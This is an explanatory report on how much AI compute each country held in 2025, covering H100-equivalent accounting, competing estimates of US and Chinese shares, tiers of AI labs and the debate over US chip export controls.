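# World AI compute by country in 2025 and the role of second- and third-tier AI labs

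## What AI compute is and what a country's share of it means

AI compute is the computing capacity of chips specialised for training and running artificial intelligence models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists it as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. Unlike the other two, it is physical. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published algorithm, but a chip sits in one building, draws its power there and can be used only by people its operator allows. Governments can therefore count compute, subsidise it or stop chips at a border. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China through export controls, which forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them.

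Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. China is a distant second, and every other country has a few per cent or less. The companies with the strongest models are also American, though firms in China, France, Canada, India and elsewhere train their own models on far fewer chips. People disagree about how much these countries and firms matter and what they should do about their position. Part of the disagreement arises because people use the same term for different quantities.

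### Chips, clusters and the work they do

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of what a neural network requires. The best-known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series. Huawei's Ascend is the leading Chinese design. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 when it was released in 2022. A current chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven, and cooling and other overheads roughly double that.

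A large model needs thousands of these chips at once. Engineers link them with fast networks so that they behave as one machine, called a GPU cluster or AI supercomputer. Operators usually keep a cluster on one site because the chips constantly exchange results, which is less efficient over long distances. One of the largest sites is Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI developer Anthropic. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts it at about a million Trainium2 chips by the start of 2026.

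AI developers, or labs, put their chips to three uses:

- **Training** produces the model. The lab runs a very large body of text, images or other data through it and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The final run for a leading model can occupy a big cluster for weeks.
- **Experiments** come earlier. Researchers try out designs at various scales, generate artificial training data and do basic research.
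- **Serving**, which engineers call inference, means running the finished model to answer users. Many copies run side by side, and each needs only a small part of what training needed.

Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes the final training run as the last step of a long and costly search, though outsiders tend to think of it as the main expense. Two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research and development spending on compute in January 2026, when they were preparing to sell shares to the public. Epoch AI estimated what their published models would have cost to train and found that final runs took less than half of that spending at both. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 had the same result. Three companies is a small sample and the cost of the runs is an estimate, but the companies differ widely in size, country and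 business model. If the pattern is general, a government that buys enough chips for one large training run has bought less than half of the compute a competitive lab uses for research and development, and serving customers takes more.

The three uses also differ in how concentrated the chips need to be. A final training run is best run on one big cluster, while serving can be spread across many smaller data centres. Two countries with the same total compute could therefore be in quite different positions if one had its chips on a single campus and the other had them spread over fifty sites.

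### Counting in H100-equivalents

Chips differ so much in speed that a plain count of them is nearly meaningless. Analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the peak 8-bit arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100. "Eight-bit" refers to the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Fewer digits mean less precision and more speed, and halving the digits roughly doubles the speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the reasons for the choice: the H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and 8-bit arithmetic is now common in serving and in training at the major labs. The conversion is one line:

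H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

An H100 can do 1,979 trillion such operations a second, according to *Chip Specifications*, a table from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. Google's TPUv7 can do about 4,600 trillion, or 2.3 times as many, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e, an example used in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. It takes about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to make one H100e, so the million at New Carlisle count as roughly 670,000 H100e. A million TPUv7s therefore provide more than three times as much compute as a million Trainium2s.

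For some chips, the conversion depends on a guess. Huawei has not published an 8-bit speed for its Ascend 910C, so You et al. assume it is about twice the 16-bit speed, which makes one 910C worth a little under 0.8 H100e. The number of chips is also uncertain because most makers do not disclose their sales. In most of Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

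Even with perfect sales figures, the unit would still be what Epoch AI calls "an imperfect proxy based on specifications on paper". It leaves out memory, networking and software, which all matter most when serving models.

Memory comes first because a language model produces its answer one fragment of a word at a time, and for each fragment the chip has to read the active parameters from memory again. When the chip is handling few requests at once, it does only one or two operations for each byte it reads, according to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, although the hardware could do two or three hundred. SemiAnalysis' figures for the H100, 989 trillion 16-bit operations and 3.35 trillion bytes read from memory per second, work out to about 295 operations per byte. With few requests, then, most of the arithmetic speed that the H100e measures goes unused. Training largely avoids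 the problem because it processes data in enormous batches, so the chip does far more operations for each byte it reads.

Networking matters because big models spread over several chips. AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, put the heaviest load on the network. SemiAnalysis describes serving them as a problem of the whole system, in which machines must store long working histories and pass them quickly to one another. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that agents' ratio of arithmetic to memory varies substantially with the task and the model, so no single conversion rate could suit them all. Software can also raise a chip's output without changing its H100e rating. TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026) relays benchmark results in which improvements to an Nvidia program doubled the output per chip at some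 response speeds in about four months.

To account for these omissions, Li (2026) built an index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* that includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Li then applied the index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips seem to be better at serving than their H100e rating suggests, so a country with older chips is probably somewhat worse placed to serve users than its share of H100e implies. H100e is adequate for measuring training capacity and for rough comparisons between countries that differ by a factor of five or ten.

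### Four senses of a national share

A US cloud company could own a data centre in Malaysia, import Nvidia chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s (100,000 H100e) for it, and rent all of it to a Chinese AI lab that trains and serves its models there over the internet. Four ways of assigning this compute to a country are in use. Counting by location or by chip imports assigns it to Malaysia, counting by owner assigns it to the United States, and counting by user assigns it to China.

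| Sense of "share" | What it counts | Main evidence | Who gets the Malaysian data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location share | Chips standing on a country's soil | Satellite images, company statements | Malaysia |
| Ownership share | Chips owned by companies based in a country, wherever the chips stand | Chip makers' revenue, buyers' disclosures, analysts' estimates | United States |
| Delivered share | Chips that customs records show arriving in a country to stay, plus those it makes for itself | Trade and production data | Malaysia |
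| Use share | Chips on which a country's labs do their work | Estimates for each lab | China |

Most people have the location share in mind, but it is hard to measure directly. Epoch AI's map of large data centres covers only a minority of the world's estimated stock, and it covers China less well than the United States. US Federal Reserve staff (2026), who compared data on clusters with data on AI-related imports, warned readers to treat the Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds.

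Ownership is easier to estimate, since chip makers report revenue and their largest customers are public companies. But Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic own very little by this measure, even though they are two of the heaviest users of compute. Owners also don't necessarily use their chips to build models. Google and Meta use a significant part of theirs to choose the ads and posts that people see.

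Delivery records can help estimate national shares where the map of data centres has gaps. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an explorer, released in October 2026, that estimates these shares from customs records and domestic production. The stock of chips grows so fast that the last two years of shipments make up most of it, so total deliveries approximate a country's current stock fairly well. However, a delivered chip may sit unused for weeks or months, or leave the country again unrecorded. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that in 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. If the chips in the imagined data centre were moved to China unrecorded, they would count towards China's location share, but an uncorrected delivered share would still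 assign them to Malaysia.

The use share best reflects what a lab can do, but it has the least data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers the leading developers individually, so a national figure has to be added up from the covered labs based in each country and omits all other users.

The Malaysian case is hypothetical but plausible. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026) describes Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company with close ties to China. It spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers that it planned to rent to Chinese firms, including Alibaba. In this case, even the nationality of the servers' owner, Megaspeed, is debatable.

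Shares of compute measured by location and by ownership can look similar. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of global compute has ended up in the United States since 2022. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of global compute at the end of 2025. The two figures are close by coincidence, because those companies keep some of their chips abroad and other owners keep chips in America.

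None of the four shares measures a government's power over the chips. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, similarly distinguish between activities that belong to firms headquartered in a country and activities that take place on its territory. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, and one position is located on Swiss territory. For Vietnam, the figures are one and four. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither connection alone establishes government control. In the imagined data centre, the US government can give orders to the owner, the Malaysian government to the people who run the building, and the Chinese government to the tenant.

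### Three tiers of labs

AI labs can be roughly ranked in three tiers. First-tier labs develop the strongest current models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Second-tier labs, such as Meta in the United States and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba in China, have best models that trail those by some months. Third-tier labs, such as Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and Sarvam in India, train their own general models on far less compute and trail further behind. Companies that only adapt somebody else's model are not included in these tiers.

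The tiers are based on two measurements, model lag and compute. Model lag is the time a lab takes to reach a given level of capability after the world's best model first reached it. It is usually measured on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into a single score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026, beating the previous best of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A lab that reached 169 today would lag by the time that has passed since Astra reached it. Compute differs greatly between tiers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* calls many Chinese and open-model companies "compute-poor", and notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) together.

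The tiers are a working convention with loose boundaries and no official definition. A lab can change tier with one good or bad release. Lag and compute usually indicate the same tier. When they conflict, the tier is based on lag, because lag reflects what a lab has achieved with its chips.

Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, are borderline cases between the first and second tiers. Meta is among the world's largest owners of AI compute and rents more from Google and the cloud company CoreWeave. Its hardware alone would put it in the first tier, but its models put it in the second. According to Epoch AI, xAI was the only major company devoted purely to AI that owned most of the compute it used before the merger. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the largest AI data centre in the world, but Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest scores on the capabilities index in November 2026.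 xAI's tier depends on the month and on how much weight one gives to hardware.

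## How much of the world's AI compute each country had in 2025

At the end of 2025 the world had between 20 and 23 million H100e of AI compute. Estimates of the share located in the United States range from 68 to 75 per cent. China probably had 8 to 10 per cent, which leaves about a fifth for all other countries. Because nobody has counted the chips building by building, these figures come from three indirect methods: cataloguing clusters by location, tracing chip sales to their buyers, and following chips through customs.

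The catalogue of clusters comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). The estimates by owner come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The customs estimate is the newest and comes from the explorer that Epoch AI released in October 2026.

| Method | Date of the data | What it covers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters by location | Early 2025 | 10–20% of world capacity | about 75% | 15% |
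| Chips by owner | End of 2025 | Chips from the five largest designers | 71% (five hyperscalers only) | just over 5% |
| Customs records and domestic production | 2022 to 2026 | Chips delivered since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |

The three estimates are not fully independent. Several people who worked at Epoch AI co-wrote the cluster study, and Epoch AI also maintains the cluster data, so a mistake in Epoch AI's chip performance figures could affect all three estimates.

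### Clusters by location

Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and the web for single-campus systems that could support the training of large AI models. Each system needed at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading system when it started up. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so the threshold was roughly 2,000 H100s. Many university and government machines fall below that. The catalogue has 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and 225 older ones. The national shares are based on 470 of them.

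Judging by estimates of chip production, the catalogue contains about 10 per cent of the performance of all AI chips ever made, and about 15 per cent of what the largest companies own. Pilz and colleagues still consider the distribution "broadly representative". The catalogue includes few of Google's TPUs, because Google uses them internally and publishes little about where they are. Google owns more AI compute than any other company, so this omission makes the US share too low. The Federal Reserve warns that the Chinese figures are lower bounds, which would make the US share too high, and it is hard to tell which gap is larger. Epoch AI's newer *AI data centers* dataset covered an estimated 44 per cent of world AI compute in September 2026, across 86 sites.

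The catalogue is most useful for tracking change over time. In 2019 the leading system was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,648 Nvidia chips. By 2025 Colossus was more than 50 times as powerful as Summit, and companies' share of the recorded performance had risen from 40 to 80 per cent. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and that of the leading public systems 1.9-fold, so the ratio between them rose by about 40 per cent a year.

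This shift from public to private ownership also changed the ranking of countries. Britain, Germany, France and Japan had long been strong in scientific supercomputing, much of it publicly funded, but their role in AI clusters is now marginal. Epoch AI attributes this largely to the growing dominance of big technology companies, most of them American.

China's share of the catalogue appears to have peaked at about 40 per cent in 2022, but that figure is doubtful. The world's stock of AI compute was still small then, so a few large systems could change a country's share by many points, and a catalogue built on public announcements will miss some of those systems. Pilz and colleagues also suspect that Chinese owners have since become more secretive, though they do not think this has affected coverage.

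Even so, China's share of the world's AI compute likely fell somewhat after 2022. According to Epoch AI, the amount of compute added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, led by Nvidia's new H100. US export controls barred sales of the H100 to China, so Chinese companies could take little part in that growth, at least openly.

### Chips by owner

Because companies hold most of the compute, their purchases offer another way to estimate shares. Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each designer has sold, then divides them among the buyers. It counts Nvidia's chips from 2022, Google's from 2023, and those of Amazon, AMD and Huawei from 2024. It does not subtract retired chips, but this makes little difference because the chips are so new.

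Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are easy to assign to an owner because Google and Amazon kept them during this period, but Nvidia's chips are harder to assign. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the hyperscalers using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. It raised Meta's share from about 11 to 13 per cent, for example, because the lower figure would have meant that Meta was spending a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips during an AI boom.

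The estimate for the American cloud company CoreWeave is the best documented. CoreWeave reported 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later. The increase comes to 1,472 watts per added chip, about what an H100 and its share of the server and other computing equipment draw. In 2025 the company published only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts. From this, Epoch AI estimated that CoreWeave had about 852,000 H100e, allowing for the higher power consumption of newer models and including chips that did not yet have a powered building. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that the chips should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

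By this method, Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, with almost 4 million of that in its own TPUs. Epoch AI calculated that the five hyperscalers together owned 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Adding CoreWeave, xAI (550,000 H100e) and Tesla (120,000) brings the share owned by American companies to about 78 per cent. This is higher than every estimate of compute located in the United States, since some of these chips are abroad.

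Chinese companies owned about 1.16 million H100e, according to Epoch AI figures cited in the chip-industry newsletter *Weekly*. Each of the leading American hyperscalers owned more than that, and CoreWeave alone owned about three quarters as much. About 400,000 H100e of the Chinese total were Nvidia chips bought through official channels, which Epoch AI infers from Nvidia's reported revenue in China, including sales of chips designed for that market. Almost all of the rest must be Huawei chips, since AMD sold most of its AI chips to Meta and Microsoft. Epoch AI assigns every Huawei chip to China because it has found no evidence of significant sales elsewhere.

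The Chinese total deliberately excludes smuggled chips and foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. It also excludes chips from China's smaller designers, because Huawei is the only Chinese chip designer that Epoch AI tracks.

### Chips through customs

Companies in Taiwan package nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips, so trade records offer a way to trace the chips to the countries where they end up. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, describes the method. Epoch AI adds China's own production and puts the shares of the world's AI compute since 2022 at 72 per cent for the United States and about 10 per cent for China.

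According to 何, the United States took 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026. 何 also reports that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only 10 per cent of the compute, so the average chip in China has about half the rated speed of the average chip elsewhere. The article attributes this to export controls and to China's reliance on weaker models. It wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, so these details deserve less trust than the headline shares, which Epoch AI has published itself.

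For 2025 the American figure needs a small correction. The 72 per cent appears to include deliveries in the first half of 2026, when the US share was unusually high. Recent growth rates imply that those six months brought about two-fifths of all the compute delivered since 2022. If so, the US share of everything delivered up to the end of 2025 was about 68 per cent:

(72 − 0.4 × 78) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 68

This calculation is rough and could easily be off by a few percentage points in either direction. It suggests that "three-quarters", the most quoted figure for 2025, is at the upper end of the range for compute located in the United States.

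### Why China appears as 15, 10 and 5 per cent

The 5 and 10 per cent estimates differ mostly because they count different chips. The lower figure covers chips that Chinese companies bought legally from the five designers. The customs figure covers chips that arrived in the country, whoever owns them, plus domestic production. It may also include some smuggled chips, because the unmatched server imports from Malaysia appear in China's own records, so at least some diverted servers seem to pass through Chinese customs normally.

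The date of the estimate also matters, because China's share has been falling. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 and that additions that year were 2.7 times those of 2024. If the stock was 22 million H100e at the end of 2025, it was about 7.3 million a year earlier. Additions were then about 14.7 million in 2025 and 5.4 million in 2024, which leaves 1.9 million at the beginning of 2024. Chinese companies had about 244,000 H100e at that time, or about 13 per cent. Over the next two years their stock nearly quintupled, but their share fell to 5 per cent. The cluster catalogue dates from early 2025 and includes many older machines, so even with perfect coverage it would show a higher Chinese share than sales data for the end of 2025.

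Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, within a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate covers only chips that physically moved into the country, so it does not overlap with rented foreign data centres. It should also overlap little with the 1.16 million, which includes only official sales. Adding the smuggled chips to China's total does not change the world total, because Nvidia sold them and they are already counted under another owner.

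The world total is less certain. It is about 23 million H100e if 1.16 million is 5 per cent of it, but 20 million if Google's 5 million is a quarter of it. Both percentages are rounded, so the actual total may lie between the two.

| Smuggled chips added (H100e) | Compute in China (H100e) | Share of 23 million | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.16 million | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| 290,000 (low estimate) | 1.45 million | 6.3% | 7.3% |
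| 660,000 (median) | 1.82 million | 7.9% | 9.1% |
| 1.6 million (high estimate) | 2.76 million | 12.0% | 13.8% |

China's share is 8 or 9 per cent under the median estimate, close to the customs figure. Including chips from smaller Chinese designers would raise this share somewhat. Even the high estimate is below 15 per cent, so the cluster figure is probably too high for the end of 2025. None of these figures include the foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent.

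### A ranking that counted planned data centres

A widely copied set of figures for countries other than the United States and China comes from *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by the data-centre company TRG Datacenters. It places the United Arab Emirates second in the world with 23.1 million H100e and China seventh with 400,000, behind Saudi Arabia, South Korea, France and India.

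These figures cannot describe 2025. The total for the Emirates alone is about as large as the whole world's stock at the end of that year, and the ten ranked countries total 79 million H100e. The ranking also lists only 188,000 AI chips for the Emirates, so each chip would have to equal more than 120 H100s, when the best chips of the time equaled about two and a half.

TRG Datacenters made the error by adding planned sites to existing ones. Its source, the Epoch AI dataset that grew out of the cluster catalogue, lists both and labels each entry as planned or existing. Two planned sites account for nearly the whole Emirati total. One is the second phase of a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, due in 2030. The dataset puts it at 20 million H100e and describes that figure as a very rough estimate from the stated power capacity. The other is the second phase of Stargate UAE, planned for 2029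 and entered at 2.5 million H100e. Stargate UAE is part of the same campus, so TRG seems to have counted it twice.

Planned sites also explain the other surprising totals. South Korea's 5.1 million H100e comes from a single three-gigawatt project that its backers hope to finish in 2028. Almost all of India's 1.2 million comes from a data centre that Reliance Industries planned to build in Gujarat. Nearly all of Saudi Arabia's 7.2 million comes from two projects due for completion between 2028 and 2031, and most of France's 2.4 million comes from four sites planned for 2028.

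Twelve planned sites also make up most of the American total, about 36.6 million of 39.7 million H100e. More than half of that comes from one rumoured Meta campus, which the dataset marks as unlikely.

China ranks so low because the dataset has little information about Chinese plans. For this reason, Federal Reserve staff left China out of a chart of planned expansion up to 2030 that used the same data. The ranking therefore compares an incomplete list of China's existing machines with what other countries hoped to have by around 2030.

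### The remaining countries

Much less is known about the countries below China once planned sites are excluded, but it is possible to set a limit on their combined share. All countries other than the United States and China together have 10 per cent of the world's compute in the cluster catalogue and 18 per cent in the customs estimate. Counting by ownership leaves about 17 per cent, but that includes smuggled chips and the smaller American cloud companies. Europe, Japan, the Gulf, India, Canada, South-East Asia and the rest of the world share this remainder, so a single country could have 5 per cent only if most of the others had very little.

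In Nvidia's accounts, 15 per cent of data-centre revenue in 2025 came from projects the company calls "sovereign AI", meaning compute built to strengthen a country other than the United States. Nvidia says these customers are mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain. Since other designers also sell AI chips, the projects probably took less than 15 per cent of the compute sold that year, with most of it split among those five countries and a number of smaller buyers. Epoch AI points out that "sovereign AI" is a marketing term without a clear definition, and that companies own most of the projects, even where governments promote them.

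The next table summarizes the available data on individual countries. "Recorded clusters" are the totals in the TRG ranking minus the large planned sites. They are not national totals, because they may include some smaller planned clusters and they omit any existing cluster that the dataset missed. A dash means that the published summaries have no figure. Epoch AI's databases of clusters and chip imports contain more detail.

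| Country or bloc | Other evidence on its position in 2025 | Recorded clusters (H100e) | Large planned sites (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | No total; Finland has 72,000 recorded | — | See France |
| France | Marginal in clusters; a main location of Nvidia's "sovereign AI" customers | 100,000 or less | 2.4 million by 2028 |
| Germany | Marginal in clusters | 51,000 | — |
| Britain | Marginal in clusters; a main location of "sovereign AI" customers | 120,000 | — |
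| Canada | A main location of "sovereign AI" customers | — | — |
| Israel | — | — | — |
| India | — | 100,000 or less | 1.1 million by 2027 |
| Japan | Marginal in clusters | — | — |
| South Korea | — | 100,000 or less | 5.1 million by 2028 |
| United Arab Emirates | — | About 500,000 | 20 million by 2030 |
| Saudi Arabia | — | About 100,000 | 6.6 million by 2031 |

The planned totals for the two Gulf states are lower here than in the ranking because they count each campus once.

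100,000 H100e was about 1.4 per cent of the world's stock at the beginning of 2025 and at most 0.5 per cent at the end. The records of clusters are too incomplete to rank the countries. One missing data centre could easily account for the difference between Britain's 120,000 H100e and Germany's 51,000, for example. Israel and Canada are the largest gaps in the table, but the lack of a figure does not mean they have little compute.

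### How fast the total grows

Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that the total stock of compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The results are compatible because the first covers only new chips, while the second covers the whole stock over a period that includes the surge of 2023. Growth in the stock has since slowed towards that of new sales, to threefold in 2025 and 2.6-fold in the most recent year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown in sales, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

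When the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.6-fold in a year, a country that buys nothing keeps less than two-fifths of its share. To keep its whole share, it has to add 1.6 times the compute it already owns. The absolute quantities are also changing quickly. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than all the compute in China at the end of 2025, if the median estimate of smuggling is right.

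The planned Abu Dhabi campus would have 20 million H100e, as much as the whole world had at the end of 2025. If the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 2 billion H100e by the end of 2030, and the campus would be about 1 per cent of the total. If the stock only doubled each year, the campus would be about 3 per cent.

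## The case for keeping AI chips in American and allied hands, and the case against

American companies own about 78 per cent of the world's AI compute, and American designers supply most of the chips in it. Some US policy analysts want to protect this position by denying China the best chips and building new data centres in democracies. Opponents, who for years included the head of Nvidia, say that denying China these chips helps Chinese chipmakers, antagonises friendly countries and fails to keep the chips out of China. US rules have moved back and forth between the two positions since 2022.

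### Why deny chips to China and build among allies

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that chips are the one ingredient of AI in which the United States is clearly ahead. McGuire judges that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. If McGuire is right, selling chips to China means giving up the only clear advantage the United States has in AI. The compute used for a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a country short of chips will find it harder each year to keep up. The Chinese lab DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint.

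McGuire was responding to the Trump administration's announcement on 8 December 2025 that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. It has over six times the processing power of the H20, a weakened version that was previously the best Nvidia chip China could legally buy. McGuire calculated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, they would provide more compute than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, even on generous assumptions about Huawei's output. They would also provide more compute than China probably had in total at the end of 2025. If four big Chinese internet companies shared them equally, each could build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus was at the time.

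The assumption of three million was reasonable. It would have been about 9 per cent of the compute Nvidia was likely to produce that year, whereas China had accounted for 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls.

In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) worry more about where data centres will be built. They call the American lead "fragile" because US electricity grids are short of capacity, permits are slow and local opposition is growing. The United States may therefore run short of power for its chips. China lacks chips, but it generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024 and has more than enough power for every chip it can plausibly make.

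Phillips-Robins and colleagues see political as well as commercial stakes. A government can tax, inspect and regulate a data centre on its own soil, and it has a say in which safety tests the models there must pass. They expect authoritarian governments to use powerful AI for repression and military dominance, and to hide accidents. They also argue that a comfortable lead for democracies would make AI safer, because a close race would tempt them to cut corners on safety.

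To find out what attracts data centres, they built a financial model of a 100-megawatt site in ten countries. The American version is worth roughly $10 billion over its life. The model gives these losses from various setbacks:

| Change to the US data centre | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Doubled electricity price | $441 million |
| Loss of state tax incentives | $338 million |
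| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariff on servers | $172 million |

Delay is expensive because a site of this size earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Most of that income is only postponed, but later income is worth less, and some of the capital sits idle in the meantime. Cheap land and labour make little difference, because chips and other computing equipment account for 70 to 80 per cent of the capital cost and sell for similar prices everywhere.

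The typical time from project approval to first operation is 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The ranking by value closely follows these times, with the Emirates first, the United States second and Germany last. An extra year of delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, India and Canada.

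Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe these results as tentative. Their model measures time only from when a project has its main permits, so it leaves out the permitting delays that they most want governments to shorten. It also omits China, so it can indicate which friendly countries are likely to win investment but cannot show that the American lead over China is fragile. Customs data so far suggest the opposite, since the United States had a larger share of new compute in the first half of 2026 than of the existing stock.

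Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a loose coalition of democracies without a treaty or a central body. Canada would contribute hydroelectric power, northern Europe its cool climate and Australia its sunshine. The United States, its allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone. Members would approve each other's investments faster, secure critical minerals jointly and share safety research and incident reports. The Gulf states would be partners too, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise against relying on them heavily because of their ties to China and the danger of war. Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026.

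Europe's slow progress on large AI data centres shows how far the coalition has to go. In June 2025 the European Commission had 76 expressions of interest in its plan for such centres, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips. By December Abilene was running about 100,000 of them, while the Commission had still not issued its formal call for proposals.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

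In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. Related controls keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China and stop foreign factories such as TSMC's from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies. Nvidia could still sell weaker chips, including the H20. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer, but the Chinese government refused to let the chips in.

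By then the United States had also tried to regulate sales to the rest of the world. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three groups. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, sets out the terms:

| Group | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
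|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Unlimited |
| Middle | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the Emirates | 49,901 H100e per country until the end of 2027, with exceptions |
| Bottom | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under a US arms embargo | None, as a rule |

The cap was about 0.2 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Buyers in the middle group could acquire up to 1,699 H100e without a licence, and these did not count towards the cap. A company that met strict security requirements could acquire up to about 320,000 H100e by the end of 2027, but US officials would look closely at its efforts to drop Chinese suppliers. American cloud companies that wanted a general permit to build abroad had to keep at least half of their AI compute at home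 and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-group country. The stated aim was to keep the middle group at least a generation behind the best models.

The framework was meant to leave fewer spare chips in countries from which smugglers could send them to China, and to keep the largest training runs in the United States and its closest allies. After protests from industry and foreign governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

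The H200 decision followed in December. Since January 2026, US officials have reviewed applications to sell H200s to China case by case. The chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, which lets the US government collect a 25 per cent tariff. The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

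This time the Chinese government was the main obstacle. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Levi Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first arrivals in August. Each approved company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips under its US licence, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports. On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

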